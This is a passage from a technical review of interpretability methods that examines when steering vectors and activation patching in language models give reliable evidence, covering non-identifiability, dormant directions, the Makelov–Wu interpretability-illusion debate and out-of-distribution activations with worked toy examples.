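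Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the examples so that the trait answer was A as often as B, which should have kept a preference for either letter out of the vector, but the slopes still depended on the letter. Steering worked better with B as the trait answer in a dataset about accepting changes to the model's goals, and with A in one about self-awareness. If later layers simply read the trait from the vector's direction, the letter should make no difference.

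They also tested the vectors under changed instructions. The effects were usually weaker, but datasets that steered well under the original instructions tended to steer well under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. This consistency is better evidence of a stable direction than a straight dose-response line on one kind of prompt.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined what distinguishes the datasets that steer reliably. On 36 of the datasets, with the same Llama model, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and this share varied greatly between datasets. Two properties of the activations used to build the vector predicted both the size of the effect and the share of questions where it was reversed.

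Directional agreement is the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of examples. It is 1 if all the pairs differ in the same direction. It would be only about 0.06 if 250 pairs, the number Braun used, differed by equal amounts in unrelated directions. Averaging those differences would still produce a steering vector, but it would describe hardly any of the pairs.

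The other predictor is separability, the distance between the two groups of examples along the steering vector relative to their spread:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √[(variance₊ + variance₋)/2]

If the means are 5 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 2.5 and the groups overlap only a little. If the standard deviation is 10, d′ is 0.5 and they overlap heavily.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit that explanation, but they would also arise if the texts in some datasets differed in several unrelated ways. Braun found directions that completely separated the two groups even in a dataset where steering worked badly. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour linearly, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions some direction will separate almost any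 1,000 points into their two groups, and Braun measured the separation on the same activations used to find the direction.

High agreement and separability rule out a dormant direction, but neither shows that later layers read the one they describe.

### What each shape is evidence for

| Curve | What it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at small doses | The vector overlaps with the gradient | Nearly any direction |
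| Straight over a wide range, on single inputs | Later layers respond almost linearly along the vector | A dormant direction |
| Flat at both ends | Something limits the response | A floor or ceiling in the measure, or rescaling inside the model |
| Rising, then falling | Large doses disrupt the effect | A judge that gives broken text a low score |
| Same change for both signs | A general effect of disturbance | Curvature along this particular vector |
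| Smooth average of yes-or-no answers | The dose affects how many inputs switch | Inputs that each switch abruptly at a different dose |

The last row matters because researchers often cite a graded response as a sign of a continuous variable. If each of 100 prompts switches abruptly from refusal to an answer at its own threshold, the share of answers still rises smoothly. Log-odds for individual prompts can show whether each one responds gradually or switches abruptly.

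Reports of steering experiments should therefore include curves for both signs, measured on the same prompts, and the slope for each input as well as the average. They should also include the standard deviation of unsteered activations along the vector, to show how unusual each dose is. Experiments need more than one random control vector, each tested with both signs, because a vector no better than random would beat one random vector half the time but would beat all of 19 only one time in 20.

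The same plot should also show the model's coherence at every dose. Braun and colleagues recommend testing steered models on small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring how well they still predict high-quality text. They also recommend using open-ended writing alongside multiple-choice questions, since a shift between the letters A and B may not carry over to what the model writes.

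## Can different directions produce the same effect?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the direction of a steering vector is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data would determine it, because infinitely many other vectors would produce the same behaviour. They therefore argue that behaviour can never justify calling a steering vector the model's direction for, say, formality, even if the vector works on nearly every prompt and beats random vectors of equal length.

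### The null-space argument

A model's output is a list of logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. Let J be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the activation, so that each row is the gradient of one logit. For small α,

logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

If Jv₀ = 0, then v₀ is in the null space of J. For any number β, J(v + βv₀) = Jv, so v and v + βv₀ have the same effect to first order, even if they point in very different directions. For example, suppose activations have two entries and the output depends only on the first. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) then have the same effect, although the cosine between them is −0.6.

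The algebra is correct, but it does not prove the full claim. Venkatesh and Kurapath call two vectors equivalent if they give identical outputs for every prompt and every strength, but the argument shows only that the outputs agree to first order, for edits at one layer. The null space of J may also contain only zero. With about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and 4,000 entries in an activation, J has far more rows than columns, so it can have full rank. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this but expect only a small number of directions to have much influence. The other directions would then be nearly null, and a large enough edit along one of them could still change the output.

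Venkatesh and Kurapath's second argument needs no approximation. If the activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights are changed to undo this, Av steers the new model exactly as v steered the old one. But this compares two models with different weights, much like the rotations that Elhage and colleagues described. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that it does not give a second vector with the same effect in a model whose weights are fixed.

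The case is stronger when researchers measure behaviour with a single score, as they usually do. J then has only one row, the gradient g, and every vector v′ with g·v′ = g·v has the same first-order effect. In a d-dimensional activation space, these vectors form a (d − 1)-dimensional hyperplane, whatever the model. Some of them can even be perpendicular to each other. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular vectors with g add up to at most 1, so as many as 16 such vectors of equal length can have the same effect if each has a cosine of 0.25 with g. Vectors four times as long need a cosine of only 0.0625 to produce that effect, so there can be as many as 256 of them.

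### Does one null space serve every prompt?

J changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no first-order effect on one prompt's score may affect another's. If each prompt gives one score, N prompts impose at most N conditions on v₀, so v₀ can still vary in at least d − N dimensions. For example, in a model with 4,096 dimensions, a test set of 500 prompts leaves at least 3,596 dimensions in which v₀ can vary with no first-order effect on any score. Each new prompt can add a condition, so testing on new prompts can distinguish some vectors that looked equivalent on the original set.

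Venkatesh and Kurapath make the stronger claim that the same directions are null for all prompts, so more prompts would not help. They assume this without measuring it. They estimate that 57 out of 4,096 directions are influential in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, but they base these estimates on the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, not on J. Covariance measures where activations vary, not which changes affect the output. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, this method would count the dormant unit h₂ as null, although the output is more sensitive to h₂ than to any other unit. Also, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions, however many directions affect the output.

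*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the null space is the same for every prompt. Ostrow and colleagues computed matrices of derivatives from a middle layer to the final layer in four language models, on texts including news, mathematics and code. The average matrix did not resemble the matrices for individual contexts, so a direction that is null in the average may still have an effect on individual prompts. They also found directions whose effects were much more consistent across contexts than those of random directions, so prompts share some structure.

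Perhaps only a few directions matter for any one input, even if which ones matter differs between inputs. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computed a related matrix for single inputs and found that its effective dimension fell steadily through the layers.

### Equivalent vectors or weak ones?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim by steering the same two models at a middle layer, using difference-of-means vectors for traits such as formality and politeness. They added random vectors perpendicular to v and compared the resulting texts with those from v alone, mainly by counting marker words. In an earlier version with three traits, the average difference was 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. With five traits, the averages were about 0.12 and 0.13. All four are below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a negligible difference. Two extraction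 methods produced vectors that pointed in different directions, with cosines between −0.54 and +0.32.

Similar effects are unsurprising if the added vector is short compared with v, because v and the combined vector are then almost the same. The additions had length 1, and Venkatesh and Kurapath do not give the length of v. If v had length 10, its cosine with the combined vector would be 0.995. In the earlier version, they scaled the addition so that the combined vector was about as long as v. Since the addition is perpendicular to v, it must again be short. If the combined vector is at most 5% longer than v, the addition is at most 32% as long as v, and the cosine is at least 0.95.

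The experiment also needs to show that v changed the behaviour, since two vectors that both do very little would look equivalent. The main comparisons are between steered texts and don't include trait scores for unsteered text. In the three-trait version, random perpendicular vectors used without v had 96–101% of v's measured efficacy. This is a problem for the null-space argument, because a vector in the null space should do nothing on its own. It is more likely that none of these vectors changed the scores much than that random directions make text formal, polite or funny as effectively as vectors built for the purpose.

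The earlier version also compares logits directly. With ℓ for the logits, and with v⊥ and v_rand both as long as v, it reports

R = |ℓ(v) − ℓ(v + v⊥)| / |ℓ(v) − ℓ(v_rand)|

R would be about 0.71 even if the model responded equally to every direction and had no null space. The numerator would be the effect of one random vector, and the denominator would be the distance between two unrelated effects of the same size, which is √2 times as large. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat values below 1 as support for equivalence, but R can be below 1 without a null space.

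We can instead use R to roughly estimate how strongly v affects the logits. If the responses are linear and the effects of v and v_rand are unrelated, v moves the logits √(1/R² − 1) times as far as a random vector of the same length.

| Model and trait | R | Estimated effect of v relative to a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, humour | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Qwen, formality | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.75 | 0.88 |
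| Llama, humour | 0.64 | 1.20 |
| Llama, formality | 0.49 | 1.78 |
| Llama, politeness | 0.65 | 1.17 |

By this estimate, all three Qwen vectors moved the logits less than random vectors did. A vector could still affect its trait more than it affects the logits as a whole, but the experiment gives little evidence of that.

The results also varied more than the averages indicate. When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the three-trait test on four kinds of prompt, the 24 differences ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations. All were too large to count as negligible by their threshold, and seven were above 0.5. They had expected scores under the two vectors to correlate strongly, but with ten random vectors per trait, the average correlations were only 0.02 to 0.41. Random sampling of the texts may partly explain the low correlations.

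If a better experiment showed that most random additions have no effect, that would be consistent with a model in which only a few directions matter and v contains a real formality variable along with many irrelevant components. The result would be a reason not to interpret every component of v, but it would not be evidence against the variable.

### Different vectors that do work

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared steering with no steering. For each of 36 datasets, they built seven vectors for Llama-2-7B, varying whether the training prompts included the answer, an instruction or five examples. Averaged across the datasets, all seven types of vector made the target answer more likely, and no type was clearly best. Yet vectors built from the same questions with different prompts had cosine similarities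 ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Resampling 200 or more examples within one type gave vectors with cosine similarities above 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between types.

However, these vectors seem to be different interventions with similar average effects. Braun found that their effects correlated strongly across datasets, often above 0.8, but much less across individual questions. One type's effects even correlated negatively with those of several others. If the vectors differed only by a direction that has no effect on any prompt, they would have the same effect on each question, at least at small steering strengths.

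Two steering vectors with a low cosine can still act on the same variable. If each has a cosine of 0.26 with one common direction and they are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is only 0.07. Averaging seven such vectors would raise the cosine with the common direction to about 0.59. So if the common part causes the steering effect, the average should steer better than a typical single vector of the same length.

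A difference of means also depends on its contrast set, the texts whose average the researcher subtracts. Suppose the average activation is (6, 4) for texts about dogs, (2, 4) for cats and (6, 0) for wolves. Dogs minus cats gives (4, 0), and dogs minus wolves gives (0, 4). These vectors are perpendicular, and the first may reflect species and the second tameness. Even if both made the model write about dogs, there would be no reason to single out either as "the dog direction". Gangloff's alternative vectors are a real example, because their contrast set led them to promote the connectives of a mathematical derivation.

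Training a vector directly avoids the choice of contrast set, but the result then depends on the random seed. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained steering vectors in Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the model learned to predict the outputs of a function known only by a meaningless codename, and then had to describe the function in words or code. Adding a trained vector at the codename was enough for the model to do this, and on this kind of task such vectors did at least as well as fine-tuning.

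For one function, Wang and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, and the resulting vectors had low cosines with one another. They also had low cosines with another candidate vector, the average activation on the function's real name minus the activation on its codename, which steered well in early layers too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the function and that training finds this representation. If there were only one vector to find, the vectors from different runs should have been more similar, unless the part they share is small. The vectors that a single fine-tuned module added at different tokens nearly always lay along one line, but similarity within a run is weak evidence that there is only one vector to find.

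Vectors can even perform equally well while changing the output differently. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found similar performance on reasoning tasks. But the last-layer vector's shift to the final activation had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the shifts from the other vectors. The null-space argument does not cover this case because it concerns vectors that change all the logits in the same way.

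### What an effect can identify

The vectors v + v₀ that are equivalent under the null-space argument all have the same component outside the null space. So to first order, an effect determines only a class of vectors, and choosing one of them requires another rule. *Activation Flow* (2026), which constructs steering edits from derivatives, describes a standard rule that uses the pseudo-inverse of J to select the shortest vector with the required effect.

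The shortest vector that produces an effect may not be one the model uses. In the three-unit network, the output is 2h₂ + h₃, and the shortest change that raises it by 1 is (0, 0.4, 0.2), which points mainly along the dormant unit, h₂. When the input rises by 1, the activation changes by (1, 0, 1), which also raises the output by 1. Their difference is in the null space, so measuring the output cannot distinguish the two vectors.

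Getting similar vectors from several methods does not show that a model uses a linear variable either. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors built from different datasets had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 in Qwen-3.5 9B but had no effect on behaviour.

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a workshop abstract of Venkatesh and Kurapath's work, lists assumptions that would make a direction identifiable: statistical independence, sparsity, validation in several environments, or consistency across layers. In the full paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that varied prompts alone are not enough, but they do not test whether independence, sparsity or invariance constraints work. Such assumptions can identify the variable the model uses only if that variable satisfies them.

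Sometimes we may need to identify a subspace rather than a single direction. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that several methods gave distinct directions with comparable control over one behaviour. They propose measuring the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls a behaviour.

In the three-unit network, one extra condition would single out h₃: the unit must vary with the input as well as affect the output.

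## Can an edit succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use?

We can rule out h₂ in the three-unit network by requiring that a direction vary with the input and affect the output, but this doesn't single out h₃. A direction can meet both requirements by combining two unrelated parts, one that varies with the input and one that affects the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along such a direction can change a model's output exactly as if the right variable had changed. They call this an interpretability illusion.

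### One direction with two unrelated parts

Patching along a unit vector v replaces the activation h with

h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

where h′ is the activation from the other input. This changes the output only if the reading along v differs between the two inputs and later computation responds to movement along v.

Suppose that a direction d varies with the input but lies in the null space of everything that follows. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. Suppose also that m is a dormant direction perpendicular to d. Patching along d changes the activation but not the output, and patching along m changes nothing, because both inputs have the same value there. But patching along v = (d + m)/√2 adds

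½ (d·h′ − d·h)(d + m)

to the activation. The difference between the inputs along d sets the size of the edit, and the part of the edit along m changes the output.

In the three-unit network, h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Suppose the input is x = 1 and the patch comes from a run with x′ = 5. The readings along (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, but h₃, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1.

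| What the patch replaces | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Reading along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Replacing both of the first two units has no effect, although they contain the misleading direction. This suggests testing real models by patching the direction and then the whole component that contains it.

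### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about whether the repeated name came first or second to the residual stream. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, use this signal to find and copy the other name.

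The MLP of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and that analysis found that it contributes little. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately. In GPT-2 Small, it expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden units and then maps these back to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the space of hidden activations therefore have no effect on later computation.

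Makelov and colleagues looked for the name-order signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model behave as a proposed causal model predicts. They trained one direction in the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both on sentences with new names and wording. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction would make the two names equally likely. The effective part of a direction is what remains after removing its disconnected part.

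| Patch | Reduction in preference | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its effective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its effective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual-stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, so in normal runs this layer does not pass on the signal its trained direction seems to carry. The direction lost about 70% of its effect without its disconnected part, even though that part cannot influence the output by itself. The disconnected part distinguished the two name orders much better than the effective part did, as the illusion requires. Patching along the direction made the MLP write a strong name-order signal into the residual stream, where it normally wrote only a weak one.

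In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the hidden units of an MLP with random weights, then added the resulting change in that MLP's output to the real layer's output. This direction had an even larger effect than the original one. Random weights contain no variable that GPT-2 has learned, so finding an effective direction by training can't show that a layer contains a learned variable.

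Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. The MLP receives the signal from the residual stream, so some combination of its hidden units will vary with the signal. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, so some combination of hidden units can also write in the direction that later components read. Training only has to find a direction that adds these two combinations together.

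### The direction that passed

The residual-stream direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Readings along it clearly separated the two name orders. Of all the attention heads and MLPs tested, only the four heads already known to write the signal contributed differently to these readings in the two orders. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the variable, because they identify which components write to the direction and which read from it in normal runs.

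In the conference version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues also argue that a residual-stream direction at that token cannot be dormant and still affect the output, because the residual stream is a full bottleneck there and nothing from earlier layers can bypass the patch. Their own toy network is a counterexample. Its hidden layer is also a full bottleneck, yet h₂ is dormant and still affects the output. Patching the whole activation at a bottleneck transfers everything the later layers receive from that token, but inputs need not vary along every direction those layers can read. The evidence for the residual-stream direction therefore depends on the other checks.

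### Editing facts where the model does not store them

A second set of experiments used facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each of 40 pairs of facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP so that patching along it from one prompt into the other would change the answer, for instance from "Paris" to "Rome". The patches often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

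These patches are closely related to rank-one editing, a method of changing a fact by adding a matrix abᵀ to an MLP's output matrix W. If h and h′ are the hidden activations for the two prompts, patching along v changes the MLP's output by

[v·(h′ − h)] Wv

If we set a equal to this vector and choose any b with b·h = 1, the resulting weight edit has exactly the same effect at that token. So every misleading patch has an equivalent edit. This can explain an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that editing works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Both editing and steering can be useful without showing where the model stores the information.

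Training on a single pair of prompts is a weakness of the experiment. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that a direction trained and tested on one pair can overfit, since it only has to produce the other prompt's answer. They would not count such a direction as a discovery about how the model represents facts. This is a good reason to test on new facts, but it does not undermine the experiment's main point, that a successful patch need not locate a fact. Makelov and colleagues say in the conference version of their paper, which Geiger also co-wrote, that the illusion seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

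### Does the test reject the right direction too?

Wu and colleagues argue that the proposed test can also reject good explanations. In the toy network, lowering h₂ by 0.4 and raising h₃ by 0.8 leaves the output unchanged, so (0, −0.4, 0.8) is in the null space. Removing this component from (0, 0, 1), the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct, leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch with this vector, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test also classifies (0, 0, 1) as an illusion.

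The value of 1.8 depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues patch the one-dimensional subspace that the effective part spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. This removes the discrepancy, because patching along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives the hidden units (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original code rescales the vector, but mistakenly say that this would make the discrepancy larger.

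However, rescaling doesn't make the test work in this network. The network has only one output, so the effective parts of all directions lie along the same line, and with rescaling the misleading direction passes too. Without rescaling, the effective part of the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the 1.8 for the correct direction. Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot identify the correct direction here. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs and different directions can have different effective parts.

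They argue more broadly that natural variation can have a component in a null space. Inputs move the toy network's activation along (1, 0, 1), which has a large component in the null space. Patching along this direction gives (5, 0, 5), exactly the activation that an input of 5 produces. Patching along only the part of this direction that affects the output, without rescaling it, gives an output of only 1.4. A disconnected component is therefore not a defect in itself. The misleading patch is suspect because it sets h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces.

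Even this judgement depends on treating the individual units as meaningful. Wu and colleagues point out that, after a rotation, the same network computes x − x + x, and patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes one of the two positive copies of the input. On this view, the patch acts on real causal structure that another signal normally cancels. The two descriptions have the same inputs and outputs, so the toy network gives no way to decide between them.

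For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues reply that near-perfect cancellation is unlikely in every MLP between two communicating components. They also argue that attention heads and MLPs have different functions, which is a reason not to redraw the boundaries between them. The experiment with random weights supports their position, because training found an effective direction even though the model had no learned pair of signals to cancel. But cancellation does occur in language models, so each case needs its own evidence.

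### Is 4.2% a find?

Wu and colleagues also question whether the MLP experiment found anything that needs explaining. GPT-2 completes about 92% of these sentences correctly, and the MLP patches reversed 0 to 4.2% of predictions. In their replication, a trained direction reversed about 70% of predictions in the residual stream but only about 4% in the MLP. They treat the low MLP rate as a failure to find the variable, which agrees with the earlier analysis of this layer.

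They add that a large percentage reduction in log-odds can correspond to a tiny change in behaviour. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by half. But GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference, with average log-odds of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a substantial effect for one component at one token, since several heads normally contribute to the prediction.

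Both sides have a point, because they use different standards. Someone who requires a patch to reverse most predictions would have rejected the MLP direction. But steering studies often count a graded change in log-odds as success, and the direction meets that standard. The low accuracy therefore weakens the objection to DAS more than it weakens the objection to relying on dose-response curves.

Wu and colleagues also object that differences in how activations are distributed do not establish causes. This is true, but Makelov and colleagues also compared several interventions. And observing normal runs is the right way to tell whether a direction is dormant, because dormancy concerns how activations vary along it in those runs.

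### Does the problem carry over to steering?

In patching, a dormant direction must be combined with a disconnected one, which determines the size of the edit. In steering, the researcher chooses the size, so a dormant direction can change the output by itself. The risk then depends on how the researcher found the vector.

| Unit vector in the three-unit network | Effect of one unit of steering | Share of the effect through h₂ |
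|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 0.71 | 0% |
| Misleading patch direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1.41 | 100% |
| Strongest steering vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5 | 2.24 | 80% |

A difference-of-means vector has no component along a strictly dormant direction, because the activations of the texts used to compute it do not vary along that direction. If they vary slightly along a direction m, sampling noise can give the vector a component along m. With 250 texts in each group and a standard deviation of 0.1 along m, the noise would typically add only about 0.009 to that component. Even at a strength of 10, this moves the activation by about 0.09 along m, less than one natural standard deviation.

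This protection covers only the texts used in the averages. Suppose a researcher builds a vector from English and French texts and then adds it to English prompts. Activations may hardly vary along the language direction among those prompts, so the direction could be dormant there even though it was not among the original texts. Steering might then show that the model can use the direction to choose a language, but not that the direction explains differences between its answers to the English prompts.

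Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a mathematical account of how construction matters for patching. Let Δ = h′ − h be the difference between the two activations and g the gradient of the output score. To first order, patching along a unit vector v changes the score by

(g·v)(v·Δ)

The product is large when v overlaps with both g and Δ, even if g and Δ are nearly orthogonal. In their two-dimensional example, the input changes the activation by Δ = (1, 0), but the output responds only along g = (0, 1). Patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of ½. A method that selects for larger effects will favour such mixtures.

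By contrast, Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that patching along the difference of means has the same first-order effect as patching the whole activation if all pairs of inputs change the activation along one line, each type of input has a fixed answer, and the test includes every pair in both orders. If those conditions held roughly in GPT-2's layer-8 MLP, a difference of means should have an effect near −8%, not 46.7%. They caution that their measurements don't transfer directly to steering, because they tested only patching.

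A vector trained to steer has no such protection. If training rewards the largest effect for a given length, the best vector at small doses points along the gradient, even if inputs do not vary in that direction. In the three-unit network, the gradient is the last vector in the table, and it works mainly through the dormant unit. Training on many prompts makes the vector work in more contexts but does not by itself remove a component that acts through a dormant unit. A trained vector that steers better than a difference of means may therefore be worse evidence about what the model normally does.

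Some trained methods do not reward the effect of patching. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes one that looks for subspaces whose contents depend on each other as little as possible. In the three-unit network, the readings along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 are always equal, so this objective would penalize putting these two directions in separate subspaces. The method is therefore unlikely to find the mixed direction, although independence alone does not show that later layers use a subspace.

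### Can a large dose open a new pathway?

Even a vector with no dormant part can activate something that is normally inactive if enough of it is added. In the film-review example, the natural readings ranged from 1.0 to 6.4. Suppose a later unit responds only to readings above 10. No review activates it on its own, but adding v raises the friendliest review's reading to 11.4, which activates the unit. Patching in another review's reading could not activate it, because no natural reading exceeds 6.4.

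One such unit would produce an effect in only one direction, so it could not explain a two-way effect alone. But a second unit that responds only to very low readings could produce the opposite effect. The dose-response curve would then be flat around zero and change only at larger doses in either direction, so a clear slope at doses within the natural range rules out thresholds like these as the whole explanation. The story experiment in OLMo cannot rule them out, because its effects became clear in both directions only at 16 standard deviations.

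Attention can create thresholds of this kind. A token with a very small attention weight a has almost no influence until its attention score rises by about log(1/a), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that some trained patches changed the output largely by redirecting attention, at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect.

This may be less common in steering. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which freezing all attention scores reduced the performance of refusal steering by only 8.83%. New attention patterns therefore can't have been the main cause of the steering effect, but a steering vector could still push MLP units past thresholds that natural inputs never reach.

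## Does leaving the natural range of activations invalidate the result?

Nearly all steering experiments leave the natural range for at least some inputs. If you add the steering vector v to the activation with the highest natural reading, or subtract it from the one with the lowest, you get a reading that no real input produces.

Patching can also push activations outside their natural range, although every value it inserts comes from a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose activations have two entries and the natural ones fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both in the disc. Copying the first entry of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, or 41% further out than any natural activation. The proof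 extends to every convex shape except a box with sides parallel to the patched axes, because only such a box lets each entry take any of its values regardless of the others.

Grant and colleagues also measured the shift in Llama models for three kinds of edit: adding a difference of means, patching with DAS, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximations (sums of a few learned directions). They calculated the earth mover's distance between the edited activations and the natural ones that each edit was meant to imitate. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to match the other set. For all three kinds of edit, the distance exceeded the baseline for natural activations.

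Steering can move an activation much further than one difference of means. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, observe that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the effective vectors were 26 times as long as the median natural change in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen.

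An activation value that occurs naturally on one input can still be unnatural when patched into a run on another, because the rest of the model is processing a different input. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this mismatch by patching attention heads in both directions between two prompts. If a head's effect did not depend on the rest of the model, both directions would give the same result. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings of heads from the two directions were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts for the name task in GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15.

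### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural range harmless if it lies in the null space of later computation. An edit that changes behaviour can't lie entirely in the null space, but the part that takes the activation out of its natural range may. A departure is also harmless when later layers respond only to the sign of a quantity. Changing its value from 3 to 1 may create a combination of values that no input produces, without changing the output.

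Models tolerate small departures in many directions. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer of six models and measured how far the activations at a late layer moved. Small rotations had little effect. The models were slightly more sensitive to rotations towards a difference of means than towards a mixture of two. With the typical exponent in their fitted formula, 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to move the activation only about 5% further than either direction alone to have the same effect. The models' tolerance of small, arbitrary disturbances is therefore only weakly reassuring about steering, which uses larger edits in directions to which the model is more sensitive.

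A departure is pernicious if it recruits a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active after the edit and affects the output. Makelov and colleagues' dormant direction is one example. Grant and colleagues show that adding a difference of means can also do this. In their example, an activation has four entries, and three units compute

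- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Class A inputs produce the activations A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs produce B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) and B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference of means is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
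|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ or B₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + v | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₁ + v | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| A₁ − v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding v moves both class B activations into class A, but B₁ crosses only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The vector also passes the two-way test from the single baseline A₁, where adding v raises the score from 0.25 to 2.0 and subtracting v lowers it to zero. Unit 3 contributes 1.5 of the 1.75 rise and nothing to the fall. So a vector built from natural activations, at its natural length, can have a two-way effect that comes mostly from a pathway the network never uses on natural inputs.

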